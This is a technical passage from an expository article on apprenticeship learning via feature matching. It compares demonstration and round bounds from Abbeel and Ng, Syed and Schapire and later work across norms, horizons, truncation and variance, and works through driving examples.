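The saving applies only to a smaller set of rewards. Equal weights of 1/8 on 64 features have a Euclidean norm of 1 but a 1-norm of 8, so the maximum-norm guarantee limits the loss under them only to 8ε. Reducing 8ε to ε takes 64 times as many demonstrations, which is the factor k again. For the still larger set ‖w‖_∞ ≤ 1, estimating each feature expectation to within ε/(2k) is enough, but the bound on the number of demonstrations then grows as k² log k. Rewards in that set can be as large as k, however, so a fixed ε is a much stricter requirement.

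### When no policy can match the estimate

So far the argument has assumed that some policy comes within ε/2 of μ̂_E. Let M be the set of all feature expectations that policies, including mixed policies, can achieve. The expert's μ_E is in M, but the noisy estimate μ̂_E need not be. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* points out that if the expert is optimal for some reward, μ_E lies on the boundary of M. A small error can then easily put μ̂_E outside M.

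In that case, the learner can at best find the point of M nearest to μ̂_E. Let η be the distance between μ̂_E and μ_E. The nearest point is at most η from μ̂_E, because μ_E is in M and is η away. But it can lie in a different direction from μ̂_E than μ_E does, so it can be up to 2η from μ_E. The estimation error therefore contributes twice, first through the distance from μ_E to μ̂_E and again through the distance from μ̂_E to M. The second contribution remains even if the learner finds the nearest point exactly.

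Syed's proof also counts the estimation error twice, once when μ̂_E replaces μ_E in the game that the learner solves, and again when the proof turns the result back into a comparison with the real expert. The proof must therefore split the tolerance into thirds, two for estimation and one for the algorithm that solves the game.

In the Euclidean norm, the error in estimating μ_E enters the learner's error bound only once. Mixed policies make M convex, and projecting a point onto a convex set never increases its Euclidean distance from any point of the set. The projection of μ̂_E onto M is therefore no farther from μ_E than μ̂_E was. Abbeel and Ng give a full proof only for an achievable μ̂_E. When μ̂_E is not achievable, they outline an argument that the algorithm converges to a small ball around μ̂_E that intersects M.

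However, the same projection can increase the distance in the maximum norm, which makes it harder to transfer the log k bound to Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. Syed and Schapire believed their bound on m also applied to the projection algorithm, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two methods, and cited a personal communication from Abbeel. Syed later wrote that the analysis carries over "with only minor changes". If μ̂_E is achievable, it does carry over, because the algorithm comes within ε/2 of μ̂_E in the Euclidean norm, hence also in the maximum norm, and the bound then follows from the triangle inequality. If μ̂_E is not achievable, the algorithm approaches the nearest point in the Euclidean norm, which can be a poor choice in the maximum norm.

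Suppose it rains on half of all trips, and rain adds 0.5 to each of 64 features at every step. The driver controls a single setting, which raises the first feature by 9 units for every unit it raises each of the other 63. If it rained on slightly more than half of the demonstrations, every total in μ̂_E is too high by the same amount η. No setting can reproduce this equal increase, because the driver doesn't control the weather.

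| Point | Error on the first feature | Error on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimate μ̂_E | η | η |
| Nearest achievable point, Euclidean norm | 4.5η | 0.5η |
| Nearest achievable point, maximum norm | 1.8η | 0.2η |

The Euclidean projection leaves a large error on the first feature to reduce the errors on 63 others. If the true reward depends only on that first feature, the learner's return is off by 4.5η. Projecting in the maximum norm instead gives an error of 1.8η, close to the general bound of 2η.

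If there are k features and the ratio is √k + 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the projection's error on the first feature is (√k + 1)η/2. Because η shrinks as 1/√m, the number of demonstrations needed to keep this error below ε grows in proportion to k. For k = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the maximum-norm formula gives about 2,120 demonstrations. With that many, if the expert's setting is in the middle of a wide enough range, the projection's error on the first feature exceeds the tolerance about a quarter of the time, instead of at most one time in twenty.

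The log k bound therefore fails for the projection algorithm in some problems. It holds for algorithms that minimize the distance in the maximum norm, with the estimation error counted twice. These include Syed and Schapire's algorithm when it runs on both the features and their negations.

### Features of bounded length

Another route avoids treating the features one at a time. Suppose every feature vector has a Euclidean length of at most B, so that ‖φ(s)‖_2 ≤ B for every state. Let X_j be the vector of discounted totals in demonstration j. Its length is at most B/(1−γ). The deviations X_j − μ_E are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms vanish when we expand the expected squared error of the average:

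E‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖_2² = (1/m) E‖X_1 − μ_E‖_2² ≤ (1/m) E‖X_1‖_2² ≤ B²/(m(1−γ)²).

The expected error is thus at most B/((1−γ)√m), with no k in it.

To turn this into a statement with high probability, note that replacing one demonstration moves the average by at most 2B/((1−γ)m). McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent inputs, then gives

‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖_2 ≤ (B/((1−γ)√m)) (1 + √(2log(1/δ)))

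with probability at least 1−δ. If half of the tolerance goes to estimation, it is enough that

m ≥ (4B²/(ε(1−γ))²) (1 + √(2log(1/δ)))².

This covers every w with ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1. For a weight budget of ‖w‖_2 ≤ W_max, m grows by a factor of W_max².

Because no step used the number of features, the list of features can even be infinite, provided that each state's feature vector has length at most B. Kernel methods use such features. For example, a Gaussian kernel on the car's speed corresponds to infinitely many features, but each feature vector has length 1, and the rewards in the budget are smooth functions of speed. The learner can still compute the distances it needs from inner products between states' feature vectors, without writing out the features.

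Of course, the number of features can come back through B. Features in [0,1] require B = √k, which makes the bound proportional to k again. Subtracting 1/2 from every feature halves the largest possible length and leaves the estimation error unchanged, because it shifts every complete demonstration's totals by the same constant. The bound becomes

m ≥ (k/(ε(1−γ))²) (1 + √(2log(1/δ)))².

Compared with Abbeel and Ng's bound, the factor k remains but log k disappears. The logarithm therefore came from using the union bound and then converting norms, while the linear growth comes from requiring accuracy in the Euclidean norm.

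*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* gives a recent bound on the number of expert samples without a factor of k. Up to logarithmic factors, its learner needs W_max²H²/ε² expert samples, where H is the effective horizon and each sample is one feature vector drawn from the expert's discounted occupancy measure. B does not appear, so the bound treats the length of the features as a constant. However, the same theorem's bound on the learner's own episodes grows with the cube of the dimension, because the learner has to explore an environment with unknown dynamics.

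### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the number of complete demonstrations that each bound requires when δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, which means a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return. Half of the tolerance is set aside for estimation. The first three columns of results assume that each feature is in [0,1], and the last assumes that the feature vector has length at most 1.

| Features k | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Euclidean norm, vector bound | Maximum norm | Vector bound with B = 1 |
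|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 11,900 | 1,200 | 4,750 |
| 64 | 100,500 | 76,100 | 1,570 | 4,750 |
| 1,000 | 2,120,000 | 1,190,000 | 2,120 | 4,750 |

Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's requirement by 177, but less than doubles the number in the maximum-norm requirement. The maximum-norm column assumes that the learner can come within ε/2 of μ̂_E. If we allow for the possibility that no policy might match μ̂_E, and split the tolerance into thirds, the figure for 64 features rises from 1,570 to about 3,530. Syed and Schapire's formula, for features in [−1,1], gives about 14,100.

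The maximum-norm figures cover only rewards with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, while the other columns cover all rewards with ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1. If the features have length at most 1 and the weights satisfy ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, both of the last two columns apply, and the learner can use the smaller figure. With these values of δ and ε, the maximum-norm figure is smaller until k reaches about 500 million. A bound that does not depend on k is therefore useful mainly for covering the larger set of rewards or for handling infinitely many features.

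The structure of the features can matter more than their number. In Abbeel and Ng's test grid world, each of the 64 features indicates whether the agent is in a particular block of cells. The agent is always in exactly one block, so every feature vector has length 1, whereas a vector of 64 features in the range [0,1] can have length up to 8. For this problem, 4,750 demonstrations are enough for the full Euclidean guarantee, compared with 100,500 in the general theorem.

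## How the number of demonstrations depends on the horizon

The bounds on the number of demonstrations contain the factor 1/(1−γ)², the square of the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the required number by 100 if the tolerance ε stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if ε grows in proportion to the largest possible return.

### Absolute and relative error

Because one demonstration's total for a feature in [0,1] can be anywhere from 0 to H, the number of demonstrations that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with (H/ε)². The proof in Abbeel and Ng first multiplies the totals by 1−γ, which puts them in [0,1]. The horizon then enters only because the tolerance has to be in the same units, as ε(1−γ). Writing ρ = ε/H for the tolerance as a share of the largest possible return, we can state the maximum-norm bound in two ways:

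m ≥ (2H²/ε²) log(2k/δ) for an absolute loss of ε,

m ≥ (2/ρ²) log(2k/δ) for a loss of a share ρ of H.

With three features and δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| γ | H | ε | ρ | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 958 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 95,750 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 958 |

Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing their reward scales.

| Reward scale | Largest return | Tolerance for a share ρ | Demonstrations |
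|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per step, added up | H | ε = ρH | (2H²/ε²) log(2k/δ) |
| At most 1 per step, averaged over steps | 1 | ε = ρ | (2/ε²) log(2k/δ) |
| At most 1 per episode | 1 | ε = ρ | (2/ε²) log(2k/δ) |

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) limits the total reward of an episode to 1 and converts earlier results to this scale by replacing ε with Hε, so a requirement of H²d/ε² demonstrations becomes d/ε². This scale allows a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 at every other step, whereas a single step on the averaged scale can contribute at most 1/H.

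If a collision ends the trip, the collision feature sums to at most 1 over a trip, however long the horizon H is. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate its expected total to a given absolute accuracy therefore doesn't depend on H.

Even when totals can reach H, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H² only in the worst case. The driver who chooses one lane per trip by coin toss is an example. With γ = 0.99, the right-lane total is 0 or 100, so its standard deviation is 50, and it takes 2,500 demonstrations to bring the standard error of the average down to 1. If the driver instead picks a lane at random at every step, most of the variation cancels within each trip. The standard deviation is then 3.5, and 13 demonstrations are enough. The variance grows with H² for the first driver but only with H for the second. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for both because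 it uses only the range of the totals.

### Cutting demonstrations short

A discounted total has infinitely many terms, but real demonstrations end. Stopping after L steps omits at most

γ^L + γ^(L+1) + … = γ^L/(1−γ)

from each feature's total. To keep this below τ, the demonstration needs at least ln(H/τ)/ln(1/γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, that is 459 steps. Syed and Schapire use the slightly longer H ln(H/τ), which gives 461.

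More demonstrations do not reduce the error from cutting each one short, because the shortened total of a nonnegative feature can only be too low. Adding half of the largest possible missing amount to each total halves the worst-case error. With γ = 0.99, this reduces the worst-case error as much as adding 69 steps to each demonstration would.

In Syed and Schapire's theorem, truncating the demonstrations reduces the tolerance by 2τ, because the proof uses the estimate of the expert's totals twice. Suppose ε = 10, γ = 0.99, and the other approximation errors are zero. Truncating at τ = 1 then requires 56% more demonstrations than using complete ones. Truncating at τ = 0.1 requires only 4% more, but each demonstration must be 688 steps long. The expert's total driving time is almost the same for both, and about 9% lower at τ = 0.3.

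When error is measured relative to the horizon H, a longer horizon makes each demonstration longer but doesn't change the number needed. If truncation may omit 1% of H, a demonstration needs 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The learner needs 958 demonstrations either way, so the expert has to drive for about 42,000 steps in the first case and 440,000 in the second.

### Stopping at a random time

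Stopping at a random time avoids the truncation error altogether. Suppose that after each step the demonstration continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. The index G of the last step then has a geometric distribution, P(G = t) = (1−γ)γ^t, and the last state satisfies

P(s_G = s) = Σ_t (1−γ)γ^t P(s_t = s).

The right-hand side is the expert's occupancy measure, the normalized, discounted frequency of visits to s. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) gives this derivation for pairs of consecutive states. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) counts from t = 1, which leaves out the starting state. If t starts at 0 instead, the features of the last state, multiplied by H, are an unbiased estimate of μ_E.

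These features lie in [0,1], so Hoeffding's inequality requires as many last states as complete demonstrations. However, a complete demonstration usually contains more information. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the discounted visit counts of one full trajectory, multiplied by 1−γ, are also an unbiased estimate of the occupancy measure. These scaled counts equal the average result over all possible stopping times for that trajectory. This removes the noise from the choice of stopping time, so the variance cannot increase.

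For the driver who picks a lane at random at every step, with γ = 0.99, one complete demonstration is as informative as the last states of 199 randomly stopped runs. Those runs would take about 19,900 steps in total, because each lasts 100 steps on average, whereas a nearly complete demonstration takes 459. For the driver who tosses one coin per trip, the last state is as informative as the whole trip, and the nearly complete demonstration takes 4.6 times as many steps as the average randomly stopped run.

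Some papers count single states sampled from the expert. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* does this in its bound of roughly W_max²H²/ε² expert samples. Drawing each state from a fresh run takes about H steps, so the expert has to act for about W_max²H³/ε² steps. Reading the bound as a number of time steps would underestimate the work by a factor of H.

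In practice, people often ignore the discounting and use consecutive states from long trajectories. These states are not independent, and without discounting they do not follow the occupancy measure either. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* calls this practice "abuse" but expects its algorithm to tolerate it.

### Long-run averages and mixing time

For a lift or a warehouse that runs indefinitely, average reward per step may be a better objective than a discounted total. The learner then has to match the expert's long-run average features. These are averages over the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state. This distribution does not depend on the starting state if the process can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

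The mixing time T_mix replaces the horizon. Zahavy and colleagues define it as the number of steps after which, from any start, the distribution over states is within 1/8 of the stationary distribution. Distance is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance to the stationary distribution falls by at least a factor of four with each further mixing time, so a learner that knows T_mix can wait four mixing times to get a state whose distribution is within 0.4% of the stationary one.

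Zahavy and colleagues use coupling from the past, which does not require the learner to know T_mix. The method starts one simulation in every state at some time in the past and merges any simulations that meet. If all have merged by time zero, their common state at time zero is an exact draw from the stationary distribution. Otherwise the method starts further back and reuses the random outcomes it has already drawn. Running the simulations forward until they all meet would give a biased sample. In the paper's two-state example, they can meet only in the left state, so this procedure would always return that state, although the chain spends only two thirds of its time there in the long run.

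The same example, which has a mixing time of 4, shows why guessing how many steps to wait is risky. Taking the state after 2 or 4 steps gave a visibly biased estimate of the average reward. Waiting 30 steps removed most of the bias but used far more simulation than coupling did. Coupling can still take a lot of computation in large problems, because the amount grows with the number of states, |S|, as well as with T_mix.

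The bound of Zahavy and colleagues doesn't depend on the horizon H because ε is now an error per step, and a discounted bound in the same units wouldn't depend on H either. They give a different reason, that one state gives an unbiased estimate of the average features, while a discounted problem needs a complete trajectory. But in a discounted problem, a single state from a randomly stopped run also gives an unbiased estimate.

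Their method also needs an expert who will act from any state the learner chooses, which recorded demonstrations cannot provide. Estimating the expert's policy and computing its long-run averages does not remove the dependence on the mixing time either, because an error of ε in each state's action probabilities can become an error of order T_mix·ε in the stationary distribution.

### One long demonstration

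A single long recording can be enough to estimate long-run averages, but it contains less information than the same number of independent observations. Suppose a driver on a two-lane road changes lanes with probability 0.01 at each step, or about every ten seconds at ten steps per second. Over a two-minute recording of 1,200 steps, the share of time in the right lane has a standard deviation of about 0.14, the same as it would have with about a dozen independent observations.

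Discounted totals are harder to estimate from such a recording because they give more weight to the early steps. If every trip starts in the right lane, the discounted share of time there is 92% for γ = 0.9, 67% for γ = 0.99 and 52% for γ = 0.999, while the long-run share is 50%. At γ = 0.99, using the long-run share instead of the discounted one gives a right-lane total of 50 instead of 67, and a longer recording does not correct this error. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) explains that the discounted and long-run distributions are close only if the process settles down quickly compared with the effective horizon. For an engine-replacement problem, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a discounted share of 0.690 for the good state and a long-run share of 0.667.

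Abbeel and Ng's driving results seem to use such undiscounted averages. Each lane entry they report for the expert is a multiple of 1/1,200, up to rounding, and the entries for each driving style add up to 1. Counting all 1,200 steps equally would produce these numbers, but discounting would not.

One recording can still yield discounted totals if it often returns to a fixed starting state and the expert's policy does not change over time. The learner can begin a new demonstration at each return, provided the previous one has run for its L steps. This doesn't work if trips start from many different states that the recording rarely visits. It also fails if the expert chooses a lane by coin toss at the start of each trip, because one trip shows only one outcome of the toss, however long the trip lasts.

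### Bounds that use the variance

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance σ² of the totals as well as their range. If we multiply the totals by 1−γ so that they lie in [0,1], estimating all k of them to within t takes at most

m ≥ (2σ²/t² + 2/(3t)) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where σ² is the largest variance of any feature's total. Take three features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.05, which is half of a tolerance of ρ = 0.1. If every feature behaves like the lane of the driver who tosses one coin per trip, the bound is about 1,020, slightly worse than Hoeffding's 958. If every feature behaves like the lane of the driver who chooses at every step, it is 69. In absolute units, the requirement for the second driver grows with H instead of H².

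Li and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a learner that does not know the dynamics and also has to interact with the environment. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

σ_E² log N_R/ε² + log N_R/ε

demonstrations. Here σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the allowed class, and N_R is the number of rewards needed to approximate the whole class closely. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, σ_E² is at most 1/4.

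Li and colleagues call the bound horizon-free because H appears only inside logarithms. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations is already free of H when total reward is at most 1. The newer bound improves on it through the factor σ_E², which can be much smaller than 1/4, but its log N_R term grows roughly in proportion to k for linear rewards. With known dynamics and ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1, applying Bernstein's inequality to each feature separately keeps the variance factor and reduces the dependence on k to log k.

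The variance comes from randomness in the traffic, the starting state and the expert's choices. If none of these is random, every demonstration is identical and a single one gives μ_E exactly. The bound still requires about log N_R/ε demonstrations in that case, so it is loose.

### When wrong actions lead to a dead end

A learner can sometimes do well even with a poor estimate of the expert's behavior. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that knows the dynamics and matches the probability of every state-action pair at every step by minimizing the sum of the absolute differences. This is feature matching with one indicator feature for each step, state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the standard analysis bounds the imitation gap by a constant times H·min{1, √(|S|/m)}. For a special class of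 problems with finitely many states, the paper reduces this bound to a constant times min{1, √(|S|/m)}, with no factor of H even in absolute units.

The class is modelled on tasks such as robot locomotion, where a robot that makes a wrong move falls and receives no further reward. Its states are either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and can lead to any good state, while every other action gives 0 and leads to a bad state. Once in a bad state, the agent can never return to a good one and receives no more reward.

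The result relies on these dead ends. The expert never enters a bad state, so even one demonstration gives the correct estimate, zero, of the probability of being in one. If the learner takes a wrong action early on, it has a positive probability of being in a bad state at every later step, which increases the matching error. An exact minimizer therefore takes the expert's action in every good state, including those that don't appear in the demonstrations. The only exception is the last step, where a mistake can't affect any later state, so the total loss is at most 1.

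Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely good starting states, one bad state and H = 2. Both demonstrations start in the first good state. At the second step, one is in the first good state and the other is in the second. If the learner takes the expert's action in the unvisited starting state with probability β, the total matching error is 2 − β. The learner therefore minimizes the error by always taking the expert's action there (β = 1).

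They also tested a problem with 19 good states and one bad state, using a single demonstration.

| H | Error in the estimated expert distribution | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 189 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 947 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1,895 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 3,789 | 0.71 |

The estimation error here exceeds the largest possible return, so the standard bound gives no useful guarantee. The learner still loses less than one step's reward. Behavioural cloning lost almost the whole return at every horizon.

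The comparison table in Li and colleagues' paper appears to understate this result. It lists the requirement as |S|/ε² demonstrations when total reward is scaled to be at most 1. Converting Xu and colleagues' bound to that scale, by replacing ε with Hε, gives |S|/(H²ε²), which is smaller by a factor of H².

The theorem covers learners that minimize the matching error exactly. If a learner's error is ε_opt above the minimum, the bound on the gap grows by 8ε_opt/c. Here c is the smallest probability, under the learned policy, that taking the expert's action in one good state leads to another given good state at a later step. If some good states are hard to reach, c is small and the guarantee weakens.

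Without dead ends, the loss can again grow in proportion to H. Xu and colleagues consider problems where the state never changes and only the expert's action earns a reward. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and four of ten demonstrations start in the first. The estimated probability of being in the first state and taking the expert's action is then 0.4 at every step, although the true value is 0.5. A learner can match 0.4 by taking a wrong action in that state a fifth of the time, with no penalty at later steps. It loses 0.1 in expected reward per step, or 0.1H in total.

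## The full error bound, from noisy estimates to the learned policy

Even with an accurate estimate of the expert's feature expectations, the learner still has to find a policy that matches the estimate, and any errors in this step add to the imitation gap.

### The matching loop

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights, with ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then plans for those weights and adds the resulting policy to its list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The margin equals the Euclidean distance from the estimate μ̂_E to the nearest mix of the listed policies, so when the algorithm stops, some mix is within ε of μ̂_E. A simpler version, the projection algorithm, keeps only one running mix. Each round moves this mix to the point closest to μ̂_E on the line between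 the mix and the newest policy.

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 bounds the number of rounds for both versions by a constant times

(k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(k/(ε(1−γ))).

The proof is geometric. Let t be the distance from the current mix to μ̂_E, and assume that some policy achieves μ̂_E. The planner uses weights that point from the mix towards μ̂_E, so the new policy gets at least as far in that direction as μ̂_E does. In the worst case, the mix, μ̂_E and the new policy form a right triangle with the right angle at μ̂_E. One of the two shorter sides has length t. The other has length at most D = √k/(1−γ), the largest possible distance between two vectors whose k entries lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The new mix is the point on the longest side closest to μ̂_E, so its distance t′ is the height of the triangle:

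t′ ≤ tD/√(D² + t²).

As long as t is above ε, each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The distance starts at no more than D, so counting the rounds needed to get from D to ε gives the theorem.

Lemma 3 in the paper, which this step relies on, mistakenly bounds the lengths of the vectors by k/(1−γ) instead of √k/(1−γ). The looser bound would multiply the number of rounds by k, but the proof of the theorem uses the correct one. Ambainis and Lim restate the lemma with √k.

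The logarithm is unnecessary too. Squaring and inverting the inequality for t′ gives

1/t′² ≥ 1/t² + 1/D².

Each round adds at least 1/D² to 1/t², so after n rounds the distance is at most D/√(n+1), and k/(ε(1−γ))² rounds are enough. Abbeel and Ng's bound contains the logarithm because their proof applies the slow progress of the final rounds to all the earlier ones. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* removes the logarithm differently, by showing that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure that minimizes a convex function by solving a series of linear problems.

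The same paper adds "away steps", which reduce the probability of policies that entered the mix early and proved unhelpful. If some policy achieves μ̂_E, the squared distance is then multiplied by at most exp(−(1−γ)²C²/(8k)) each round. The constant C describes the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations, and nobody has bounded it in terms of the decision process, so the rate may be very slow. With k = 64, γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the bound for ε = 1 is about 449,000 rounds, compared with 6,400 for the plain method. For ε = 0.01, the bound with away steps is smaller, at 920,000 rounds compared with 64 million. But estimating μ_E that precisely could take hundreds of millions of demonstrations, so the faster rate matters mainly when the learner knows μ_E exactly.

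Ambainis and Lim also allow for a planner that misses the best return by up to ε_RL, and replace ε² in the number of rounds by ε² − ε_RL. The last step of their proof bounds a denominator from the wrong side, but an earlier line still gives a similar result, with ε² − 1.5ε_RL, if ε² is at least 2ε_RL. Planning error appears next to a squared distance because the weights in their lemma have length t. As the mix approaches the expert, the rewards shrink, and a fixed planning error becomes large in comparison. With a planning error of 0.01, the smallest distance the proof guarantees is therefore about 0.14.

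### The game value

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent chooses weights w that are nonnegative and sum to 1. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

Since the worst weights all go on a single feature, v* is the largest smallest margin over the expert that any policy can achieve.

It is never negative. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a one-line reason, which is that copying the expert makes every margin zero. Syed and Schapire's original proof is longer because their mixed policies draw only from deterministic policies, while the expert may act at random. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

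v* = min_w max_ψ [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

For any fixed w, some deterministic policy is optimal, so it performs at least as well as the expert. The inner maximum is therefore at least zero for every w.

In the second form, the inner maximum is the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum under w, so v* is the smallest such shortfall over all the covered rewards. It is positive only if the expert is suboptimal under every covered reward, or equivalently if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

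Suppose a careless expert has totals of 1 for collisions, 4 for the right lane and 5 for speed, and the learner can choose among the patient driver (0, 10, 5), the hasty driver (1, 0, 10) and the reckless driver (3, 10, 10). Collisions are bad, so the designer reverses the sign of that feature. The best mix uses the patient driver on five trips out of six and the hasty driver on the sixth. Its totals are about (0.17, 8.33, 5.83), so it beats the expert by 0.83 on collisions, 4.33 on the right lane and 0.83 on speed. The smallest of these gains is v* = 0.83. The actual gain can be larger, and is 1.88 under the weights (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

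If the patient driver is the expert instead, v* = 0, because nobody can have fewer than zero collisions and the true reward might depend on collisions alone. It would stay at zero even if a skilled driver with totals (0, 10, 10) were available, who is faster than the patient driver and no worse in any other respect. In general, there is no guaranteed improvement if the expert is already perfect on even one feature.

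### The complete error budget

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it plans a policy for the current weights, then lowers the weights of features on which that policy does well compared with the expert and raises the others. After T rounds, it returns a mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Under any weights, some policy beats the expert by at least v*, so an exact planner achieves a margin of at least v* in every round. The update rule keeps the average of these margins close to the lowest average that any fixed weight vector would have given. The returned mix therefore has a margin of nearly v* or more under every fixed weight vector, including the true one.

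The paper's Theorem 2 adds all the approximations to this argument. With probability at least 1−δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²),

m ≥ (2/(ε′(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ),

ε′ ≤ (ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ)))/3.

The planning error ε_P is the planner's largest shortfall from the best return in any round. It counts once, and extra rounds do not reduce it. The feature-evaluation error ε_F is the largest error in the learner's estimates of its own policies' feature totals. It counts twice because the proof uses these estimates both for each round's weights and for the fixed weights in the comparison. The truncation error ε_H also counts twice. The last term, which contains ε_R, allows for rewards that are not exactly linear in the features. The proof splits the remaining error into thirds, two for sampling and one for stopping after finitely many rounds.

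Take k = 64, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible return.

| Source of error | Size | Tolerance used |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, ε_P | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature evaluation, ε_F | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Truncation, ε_H | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Nonlinear reward, ε_R | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, ε′ | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| Finite number of rounds, ε′ | 0.233 | 0.233 |

This budget requires about 28,800 demonstrations of 53 steps each and 34,400 rounds of planning. If the three approximation errors were zero, about half as many of each would be enough. The budget is sensitive to ε_R because ε_R is multiplied by the horizon. A nonlinearity of only 0.035 per step would use up the entire 0.7 set aside for sampling and rounds.

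A designer may prefer not to divide the error into equal thirds, since demonstrations take the expert's time while rounds take only computation. Allowing 0.3 for each of the two sampling terms and 0.1 for the rounds lowers the number of demonstrations to about 17,400 and raises the number of rounds to 187,000.

Evaluating features can also take a lot of computation. If the dynamics are known and the number of states is manageable, the learner can compute its own feature totals exactly by solving k systems of linear equations. If it has to simulate trips instead, keeping ε_F at 0.05 requires about 1.5 million trips per round under Hoeffding's inequality. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* needs less simulation because it runs few trips in the early rounds, when a rough direction is good enough, and increases the number with the square of the round number.

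Syed and colleagues replace the loop with a linear program. Its variables are the entries of the learner's occupancy measure and a number B. The program maximizes B subject to the learner beating the estimated expert by at least B on every feature. Solving it exactly removes the errors from planning, feature evaluation and finitely many rounds. Only the sampling error remains, counted twice, so about 6,300 demonstrations are enough in the example if they are complete and the reward is exactly linear. The largest B also estimates v* to within the sampling error, which indicates in advance how much improvement to expect. However, the program needs an explicit description of the dynamics and a variable for every state-action pair.

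### How the two algorithms compare in rounds

Syed and Schapire present the reduction from k ln k rounds to ln k as a major advantage of their method. The table uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, with exact planning and evaluation. It allocates half of the tolerance to matching in the Euclidean columns and a third in the last column.

| Features k | Abbeel and Ng's proof | Same proof without the logarithm | Syed and Schapire |
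|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,200 | 4,000 | 9,330 |
| 64 | 260,000 | 25,600 | 16,800 |
| 1,000 | 5,160,000 | 400,000 | 28,000 |

Much of the apparent advantage at small k comes from the unnecessary logarithm. Without it, the older algorithm has the smaller bound for ten features. The advantage at large k is real, but like the advantage in the number of demonstrations, it comes with a guarantee that covers a smaller set of rewards. The Euclidean methods work with a set of diameter √k/(1−γ), whereas the error of Syed and Schapire's updating rule grows only with √(ln k).

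Neither method scales better than 1/ε² in ε. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* notes that algorithms built on such updating rules cannot improve on this rate, but algorithms that use away steps can.

### Two-sided and one-sided guarantees

Abbeel and Ng's proof gives |V(ψ) − V(π_E)| ≤ ε, so the learner performs close to the expert even when the expert is poor. The guarantee V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε sets no upper limit on the learner's value. Syed and colleagues describe v* as a kind of insurance against bad experts, because it tends to be large when the expert is poor. To get this benefit, the designer must know the signs of the weights, since handling unknown signs by adding a negated copy of every feature forces v* to zero.

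Syed and Schapire also apply the method without an expert by setting μ_E to zero, so the learner maximizes its return under the worst covered reward. The zero point of each feature then matters. Suppose the collision feature is −1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. Any collision makes the worst-case return negative, so the learner chooses the patient driver. Adding 1 to the feature changes the worst case, even though it leaves the ranking of policies under any fixed weights the same. The best mix of the three drivers now drives recklessly on half of all trips. This cannot happen with an expert, because a constant added to a feature cancels in the difference between learner and expert.

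### What a mixed policy does on a single trip

The mix in the error budget contains up to 34,400 policies. Abbeel and Ng point out that k+1 are enough, because any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k+1 of them. With 64 features, the mix needs at most 65 policies.

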